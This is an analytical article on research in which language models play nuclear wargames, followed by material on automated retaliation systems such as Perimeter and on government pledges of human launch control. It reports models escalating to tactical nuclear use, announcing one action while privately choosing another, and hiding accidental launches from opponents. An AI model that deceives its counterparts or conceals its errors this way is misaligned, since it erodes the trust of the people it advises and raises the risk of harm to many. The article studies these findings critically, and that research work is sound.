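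The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats, and the teams had to plan what to do next. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six players, with 80 games for each version of the experiment.

GPT-3.5 and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, a statistical test can miss moderate differences, so the true agreement may be lower.

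All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at the Chinese boats.

Instructions did not always have the expected effect. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at the boats more often, and the two newer models chose to hold fire less often. Avoiding escalation was the last priority on the list, so the models may have been following the list rather than ignoring it. Descriptions of the players made no significant difference, even when the prompt called them pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The simulated discussions also showed what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", lacking the disagreement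 that makes a real staff useful.

Unlike most others, this study compared models with human experts, but its list of actions included no nuclear options. Its results can show that models and experts handle a naval crisis differently, but they can't show that models are quicker to use nuclear weapons.

### Payne's 21 games

The 95 percent figure comes from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta has 347 warheads but a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21. These games took 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about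 780,000 words of reasoning.

On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and privately chooses an action that may differ from it. Both sides choose at the same time, and each can see how closely the other's recent actions matched its announcements.

The models choose from 30 options adapted from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, an American Cold War nuclear strategist. Eight options are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they started. Eleven cover diplomatic pressure, sanctions and conventional war. The other ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the options from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis but gave the models only the descriptions.

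The game's rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gains territory, and the wider the gap between the two choices, the more it gains. A large enough lead wins the game. A threat to destroy cities has its full effect only if someone has already used a nuclear weapon. Full-scale nuclear war counts as mutual destruction only when both sides choose it on the same turn, so a player that launches alone can win. In a real war, the victim could still retaliate with its surviving submarines and missiles. Even a player that knew none of these rules could learn from earlier turns that more forceful actions gained territory.

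Some of the scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, the player reads that an enemy nuclear attack may be hours away and that whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, the player reads that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered".

Payne responds to the charge that he steered the models by pointing out that they behaved very differently under identical prompts. In the scenario about an imminent attack, for example, Claude began one game by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its reasoning was that the intelligence had significant gaps, and that acting on a mistake could cause the war that the action was meant to prevent. The differences between the models are good evidence that the prompts did not dictate every choice, but they don't show how often any of the models would have used nuclear weapons under more neutral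 wording and rules.

Leo Keay makes a similar criticism in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He says the King's College results offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics" because the scenarios are abstract. In his own simulations, Keay supplies a model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and runs concrete scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He found that nuclear use usually occurred when one side was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was at stake, and that it mostly stayed limited. His article gives no rates, so readers can't compare his results numerically with Payne's.

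### What the 95 percent counts

In Payne's simulations, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of games (20 out of 21). The share of games in which at least one side reached the level he calls tactical use, which means nuclear strikes on military targets, was also 95 percent.

King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), helps to explain the confusion. It uses the 95% figure for threats in its opening sentence but later quotes Payne using the same figure for tactical nuclear use.

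In the table, each model's column gives the share of its own 14 games. The last column gives the share of all 21 games in which either side reached the level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of strategic attack (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
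| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | 3 cases |

The second row probably overstates nuclear use because it includes every choice from 450 upwards, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, not strikes. Payne appears to count three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games, and no state used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the share of games with nuclear use would fall from 95 to 81 percent, which is still very high.

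The table also includes accidents, in which the game sometimes randomly replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe full-scale war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text corrects this. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which the briefing had warned of an enemy first strike.

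Claude never reached that level, but 14 games are too few to show that it never would. Even if it launched an all-out attack in 10 percent of such games, the chance of seeing none in 14 would be 23 percent. Payne acknowledges that 21 games can reveal large patterns but cannot support every finding with statistical confidence.

### Deadlines, accidents and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. The scenario in the other 12 gave the models a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed the most between the two groups. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in one of six games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one. Gemini won one of four without a deadline and three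 of eight with one.

One of the games with a deadline shows how the change could surprise an opponent. GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, and on the 18th it announced a nuclear threat but chose only a conventional attack. Its opponent, Gemini, then forecast another conventional move. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into a full-scale attack on cities. A safety test covering only the first 18 turns would have given a very misleading picture of the model.

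It is less certain that the deadline caused the change. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the two about an imminent nuclear attack and the destruction of the regime. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, though he thinks the pattern across scenarios suggests the deadlines were responsible. Playing the same scenario with and without a time limit would be a fairer test.

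Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. The models were prompted to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and opponents tended to treat the accident as deliberate. An incident channel like the one between Washington and Beijing would not help if both sides behaved this way.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a move at any nuclear level, including signals, and 18 percent of the time after a move at 450 or above.

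Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard for a model to choose, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the simulation's rules, a side that makes concessions while its opponent attacks loses ground quickly.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer the models' training texts as a plausible explanation for the results. Ankit Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie is a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley. They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less writing deals with how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their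 doubts private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie say that reasoning about how models weigh such texts is very uncertain.

The three models also had different styles. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Payne calls Gemini "the madman", after President Nixon's idea that an enemy will give way to a leader who seems irrational.

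Some of this character came from the briefing, which describes State Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado". Gemini described itself in nearly the same words when it played Beta. Payne answers that the models played both roles and that their styles persisted in each. That supports a real difference between the models, but their statements about their own personalities are weak evidence because they can echo the briefing.

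### What Payne thinks his games show

Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, calls the results "sobering" but says that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT. He is mainly concerned that the abilities the models showed in the simulations, such as bluffing and managing a reputation, will matter as models begin to advise human strategists. He also expects armed forces to use AI soon in combat decisions far below the nuclear level.

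He was especially struck that the models treated the use of battlefield nuclear weapons as one more step in a conflict. Since 1945 people have drawn the line at any nuclear use, but the models drew it only at the destruction of cities. One possible reason he gives is that models don't feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Another is that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis so far has tested it hard enough.

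Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint may come from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that such training raises the threshold for escalation but doesn't rule it out. He says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He also believes games between models could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first work out where the models reason as people do and where they don't.

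Panda and Reddie praise the design, but they think a wargame exists to study how people judge and argue under pressure. In their view, researchers can learn about language models from a game without people, but very little about how human leaders would act. They would use models to write scenarios, help players think through an enemy's options, and analyse the notes afterwards. Payne and his critics agree that researchers can learn something about the models from these games, and differ mainly on whether the games can also help explain wars between people.

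### Whether better instructions reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter, writing at the Council on Foreign Relations, tested whether users without technical skill could make a model less aggressive. They used only the neutral starting point from the 2024 eight-country game and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, play every country. They ran ten simulations for each change.

The first change was to the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

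| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten simulations in the original version, and none in the version with the instruction to consider de-escalation. Violent actions of all kinds fell by more than 80 percent both in that version and in the one with the lowest temperature. Some escalation remained, however, and by the last day the escalation scores in these two versions were only about 40 percent below the original.

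Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test and expected better-trained models to be easier to control, but that expectation extrapolates from one model. In the Taiwan Strait game, an instruction that included a request to avoid escalation made GPT-3.5 fire more often, so an instruction that works on one model may fail on another.

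A lower escalation score also doesn't show that a model gives better advice, because the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always recommended surrender would score very well. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost to every other model. Restraint was a disadvantage in that game, but a government would still want to know whether a cautious model had found a peaceful solution or had merely stopped recommending force.

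If 50 words in a prompt can cut escalation by more than half, other words can presumably raise it, and an officer who already wants to attack might write the prompt. A low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, whether its recommendations are good or bad.

### The same question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a far larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it has developed military systems based on language models. International relations specialists wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation in a crisis. The rest concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, or building a first bomb.

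The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country makes the decision and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

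The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Jensen and colleagues see the low rates of recommended use as consistent with the nuclear taboo, but worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

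These rates look very different from Payne's, partly because he counted games and this study counted answers to single questions. An average game contained about 31 choices, one by each side on each of nearly 16 turns. If every choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would contain at least one. The remaining gap probably comes from Payne's rules and deadlines, the way conflicts build up over many turns, and differences between the models. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, reached the tactical level in 64 percent of its games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to single questions.

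The answers also varied between runs, although only the order of the options changed. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, that figure was 42 percent.

Such instability matters if officers use a model as an adviser. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question. An officer who asks once will probably not get that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once. An officer who wants support for a threat could therefore keep asking until the model recommends one. Consistent answers are not necessarily safer, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

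The country in the scenario affected the share of nuclear options more than the added pressure did. Averaged across the models, that share was 31 percent when North Korea was deciding, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real countries have different policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added pressure consisted of sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. It significantly increased the share for three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

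Touchent, whom Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. All the prompts in the benchmark were in English.

A model that is cautious in a crisis may not be cautious elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The fixed answer options may have inflated the number of refusals. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. They chose it in 12 of 64 answers in the escalation sample.

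The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts often disagree sharply, so a fair baseline would need many people from different backgrounds. A rate of 23 percent is high compared with 8 percent, but without that baseline nobody can say whether either is higher than the rate for human advisers.

### From a model's answer to a nuclear war

These studies measure which options a language model selects in an invented crisis, under particular rules and wording. They help researchers compare models and find dangerous tendencies, such as failing to disclose an accident. The results do not show how likely nuclear war is, because that depends on much that the experiments leave out.

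In most of these simulations, the model plays the leader, so its choice takes effect at once. A model on a real staff would more likely summarise reports or draft options, and people would compare its work with other advice before a leader decided. The benchmark comes closer to this because it asks for a recommendation, but nobody reads or challenges that recommendation. Rivera and colleagues warned that busy officials might follow such advice with little thought, leaving the model in charge in practice. Experiments on automation bias give that worry some support, but the wargames between models did not test it.

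A simple formula shows what is missing. Let *c* be the chance of a serious nuclear crisis in a given year, and *m* the chance that a leader's staff relies on a language model during it. Let *a* be the chance that the leader uses nuclear weapons after receiving the model's advice, and *b* the chance without it. Leaving aside any effect on how often crises happen, the model changes the yearly chance of nuclear use by

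*cm*(*a* − *b*)

If *c* is 2 percent, *m* is 50 percent, *a* is 6 percent and *b* is 5 percent, the model adds a risk of one in 10,000 each year. If its advice lowers *a* to 4 percent, it reduces the risk by the same amount. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments measures any of the four quantities. Payne's 95 percent is not an estimate of *a*, because no human leader took part in his games. The lack of a human baseline matters just as much, because a model that often recommends nuclear threats adds no danger if the officers it replaces would have recommended them equally often.

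A better test would give many experienced staffs the same crisis, let some consult a model, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for steps in this direction, including a baseline of expert answers and studies of people working with models. They also want separate tests of the systems officials use, because a model with added instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the same model answering a multiple-choice question.

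## Automated retaliation and human control of launch

The language models in Payne's games could launch nuclear weapons because the rules let them. In reality, a government would have to build a machine with that power and connect it to its missiles. The most likely reason to do so would be fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. An enemy might hope to escape punishment this way, but it has less reason to try if a machine would retaliate anyway.

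A fully automatic system removes everyone who might catch a false alarm. When Petrov's computer reported five missiles in 1983, he and the officers above him could doubt it. Suppose a government puts the chance of a decapitating attack at one in 1,000 a year and believes that an automatic system would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the system does more harm than good if it launches by mistake more often than that. Engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch to be 95 percent confident that mistaken launches were rarer than this. Simulations would be much faster, but they could only test situations that somebody had thought of.

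A government that fears decapitation has options other than automated retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch in various circumstances. Britain relies on submarines that carry sealed instructions. Both arrangements leave the last step to people, who may hesitate. During an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The story comes from the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). An enemy might count on such hesitation, but it could also prevent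 a war from starting by mistake.

### Perimeter

No other country is known to have gone as far towards automatic retaliation as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand". David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it, told Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation, an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation.

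Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officials. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry, described well-hidden and heavily protected command missiles. Once in near space, they would transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in nearby silos. According to the blog post *dead hand revealed* (2010), Kataev said the Dead Hand was one of two ways to trigger these command missiles.

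Accounts differ on how the system is triggered, especially on how much people control. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone must first turn the system on. It then uses radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it finds them, it checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. If the link is dead, it passes launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

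Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a slightly different sequence. The system alerts the General Staff and waits for a reply. If none comes, it transfers authority to local commanders and fires the communication rockets, which makes it less clear whether anyone could still refuse to launch. Horowitz also says experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. The Moscow Times (2020) cites unnamed "reports" that Perimeter would launch missiles automatically, and HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' site, claims that the original design was fully automatic. These accounts could be consistent if engineers first planned an automatic version and the military then added an officer to it, but none of them is conclusive.

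Russia's present system is even harder to describe. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had led the main staff of the Russian missile forces, said in an interview that Perimeter had been modernised, according to an Interfax report translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. In the same interview he warned that Russia might adopt a doctrine of striking first if the United States put missiles in Europe, so he had a reason to make Russian forces sound formidable. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command, however modern it already was, which is consistent with Yesin's claim but does not confirm it. The Cold War version of Perimeter did not use AI in the modern sense, and there is no public evidence of whether the current version does.

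An officer in the bunker would be a real but weak safeguard. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow could produce both an explosion and a loss of contact with the Kremlin. The officer would then have to judge whether a war had begun, with less information than Petrov had and perhaps no superior to ask.

Perimeter may also have made a mistaken war less likely. Yarynich, one of its developers, argued that it guarded against hasty decisions based on unverified information. Like a secure second strike, guaranteed retaliation would let a leader wait to see whether a warning was real. The argument is reasonable, though he was defending his own work. It would also explain why Moscow did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, since a secret system could reassure Soviet leaders even though it could not deter an enemy.

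### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own because new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. They quoted a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive in six minutes, while a missile from a submarine takes about 15. They also feared that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy command centres before being detected.

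Lowther and McGiffin considered several options that did not need AI. The United States could make its forces better able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving land-based missiles around by road and rail. It could plan to strike first once intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could also place fast missiles near Russia and China, to leave their leaders equally short of time and push them towards arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all of these and offered AI as another. The president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces.

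This goes well beyond Perimeter, which in most accounts waits for nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership. The American system would assess an incoming attack and choose the response itself, so it would have all the problems of false warnings. Lowther and McGiffin were less confident than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that it could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns from repeated games of Go. They also wrote that they were less concerned with building the system than with getting Washington to recognise how little time it had. About five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks), they renewed the proposal, citing China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's expansion.

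Critics responded quickly. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argues in its subtitle that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, insist on a human in the loop for choosing targets and using nuclear weapons.

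The proposal's main weakness is that retaliation does not have to be fast. A six-minute warning is a serious problem for missiles in silos, but a submarine at sea can fire hours after an attack, as long as someone with the authority to order a launch is alive and can contact it. Keeping that person alive and in contact is difficult, but better communications and a clear order of succession would help without letting a computer start a war.

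Peter Singer, an American writer on future warfare, shares the worry about time in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He would limit the weapons that take away decision time, whereas Lowther and McGiffin would build a machine that can respond in less time. Singer notes that hypersonic glide weapons shorten the warning because they can manoeuvre around sensors and come closer before anyone detects them, although they are not much faster than older long-range missiles.

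Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, thinks the training scenario that caused the American false alarm of 1979 would almost certainly have fooled an AI system that combined all the warning data (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). A realistic exercise contains the same data as a real attack, so someone has to look beyond the data to tell them apart. Software linked directly to the radar and satellite stations might have found the mistake, as the officers did, but only if its designers had foreseen that kind of error.

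Lin also writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's article seems to contradict this, unless a president who approves a list of responses in advance counts as having made the decision.

### Whether automated threats are more believable

A state might also want an automatic system in order to get its way in a dispute. Strategists compare such disputes to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small country may not be believed, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch would do so anyway, which makes the threat more believable. But if both states rely on such systems, neither can back down, and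 the dispute could end in nuclear war.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this reasoning in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed that line. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and members of parliament read both in random order.

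| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated threat compared with Putin deciding | Willingness to cross Putin's line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | About 9 points lower |

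Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35 percent of respondents thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, so a state that makes them may face a stronger opponent.

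The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect of automation, because it told respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later experiments. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to cross the line.

The members of parliament thought nuclear use was about equally likely under both threats, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The nine-point difference is only ten or eleven people in a sample of 117, so another group might have answered differently.

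Surveys like these can show which features of a threat change people's answers, but they are weaker evidence of what a prime minister would do with Russian troops in Estonia, while consulting allies and receiving secret intelligence. Members of parliament know more about politics than the public does, but few of them would take part in such a decision. The experiments also studied only the people under threat, so they cannot show whether a Russian leader would accept the danger of having an automated retaliation system.

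Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on, a certainty that real governments would rarely have. In a real crisis, outsiders could hardly tell whether the software would launch by itself or whether someone in Moscow could still stop it. A leader might claim to have given up control over launch while secretly keeping it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the threat, and they do not recommend that any state build the system.

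### Who might take the risk

Singer argues that no government is ever likely to let a machine decide on nuclear use. One reason he gives is that such a system would have to resist every attempt to deceive it with false data, which AI has always struggled to do.

Singer's main argument is that national leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give away the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who tried would also face a public outcry, he argues, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. He thinks authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. Singer also sees little military need, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, whereas AI is most useful for finding small, moving targets. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI products, none of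 which concerned nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive about a living leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war, but less so about retaliation after that leader's death, because a machine would then make a decision the leader no longer could. Perimeter shows that even a government very protective of its power was willing to automate much of that decision. The Chinese requests are useful evidence of ordinary military priorities, but a government might not publish a request for its most secret command system.

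Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, expects a government to be more willing to gamble on unreliable software if it fears losing everything in a first strike than if it is confident its weapons would survive. By this reasoning, North Korea or Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. In 2016, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said that he liked having a "man in the loop" when explaining why the new B-21 would carry a crew. Russian sources, by contrast, have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, and Russia has announced the Poseidon torpedo.

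Russia fits the theory only loosely. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and its worry about American missile defences can explain Poseidon without any special enthusiasm for automation. Horowitz himself says the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. He also gives reasons for doubt, such as that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open.

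Singer and Horowitz disagree most clearly about dictators. Both assume that a dictator wants control. Singer concludes that one would therefore never let a machine decide whether to launch, while Horowitz thinks a dictator might prefer a machine to officers who could refuse an order. Petrov saved lives by doubting his equipment, but a ruler who feared disloyalty might see an officer like him as a risk. The ruler's choice would depend on whether he feared a malfunction or disobedience more.

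Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while a technology is new, because people then tend to overrate it. After some visible failures they may trust it too little, and their expectations come to match what it can do only with experience. A frightened government that chose a system during the early enthusiasm could be left with a dangerous one for decades, because nuclear forces change slowly.

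### What governments have promised

Four nuclear-armed states have publicly committed themselves to human control in some form. Lin collected the wording.

| State | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Whatever the use of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France, jointly with the United Kingdom and the United States | July 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
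| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| China and the United States | November 2024 | The two presidents stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stressed the need for human control but did not promise that AI would never have the authority to initiate a launch. It is therefore weaker than many descriptions of it, including Singer's, which says the two leaders agreed that AI should never have that authority. Singer also thinks the statement was easy to make because neither leader would have considered the alternative. If so, it is poor evidence that either country gave anything up. The US Congress added Section 1638 to the defence act for fiscal 2025, and Singer writes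 that it calls for a human in the loop.

Lin, Horowitz, and Schwartz and Horowitz all list pledges from the same four countries. None lists a pledge from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though those governments may have made pledges that the lists omit. The Nautilus Institute's *RUSSIA’S NC3 AND EARLY WARNING SYSTEMS* describes a Russian command centre that manages nuclear use as decided by the country's highest political and military leaders. This shows who formally holds the authority, but it is not a promise about AI.

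The pledges also leave room for AI to play a large part in launch decisions. Lin imagines a chain of command in which AI processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the attack and sends the president a confident recommendation, with nobody else involved. There is still a human in the loop because the president decides, but the president knows only what the AI has reported, and automation bias makes its recommendation harder to reject. Unlike the Chinese statement, the American and French wording covers actions that inform a decision, but Lin says it is still unclear whether the "loop" includes judging early warnings or recommending targets.

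Something like this has already happened with much simpler technology. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. People made every decision, but the program had helped convince them that they were in danger.

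Perimeter might satisfy some of these pledges. If an officer in a bunker makes the final choice, a human controls the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 statement requires. The British wording is stricter because it requires political control at all times, which a lone officer could not provide. The pledges do not cover inadvertent escalation. In one of Lin's examples, an AI system authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war hits some that the enemy also uses for its nuclear forces, although no AI is part of nuclear command.

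Lin therefore prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least force governments to consider what the person is supposed to do. He proposes five principles:

- People remain the most important part of nuclear command.
- Governments should judge AI together with the weapons and plans it serves. A state without vulnerable silo missiles, for instance, has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.
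- States should not rely on agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces, because nobody can verify them.
- Each state can still reduce the risks of its own systems.
- AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to screen the people who have access to nuclear weapons.

To help governments limit their own risks, Lin suggests asking whether mistakes would do little harm, whether companies already do something similar, whether people have time to review the output and whether they can check it against known facts. It also helps if the rest of the system works without the AI and if someone can contain a failure. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while an automatic launch system meets almost none.

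Horowitz is more hopeful about agreements. He suggests states could promise to keep a person in control of launch even if they use AI for early warning, which would rule out a fully automatic dead hand. But he expects the states least sure of their second strike to be the least willing to sign. The existing pledges partly fit this pattern. The United States, Britain and France have pledged human control, and all three keep missile submarines at sea. But China has also endorsed human control, although it has long been less certain that its weapons would survive.

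Inspectors could not confirm that any of these governments was keeping its word, for the same reasons that other military software is hard to verify. A government could also keep people in control for years and then switch to automatic launch in a crisis. Perimeter, for example, did nothing until someone turned it on, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.
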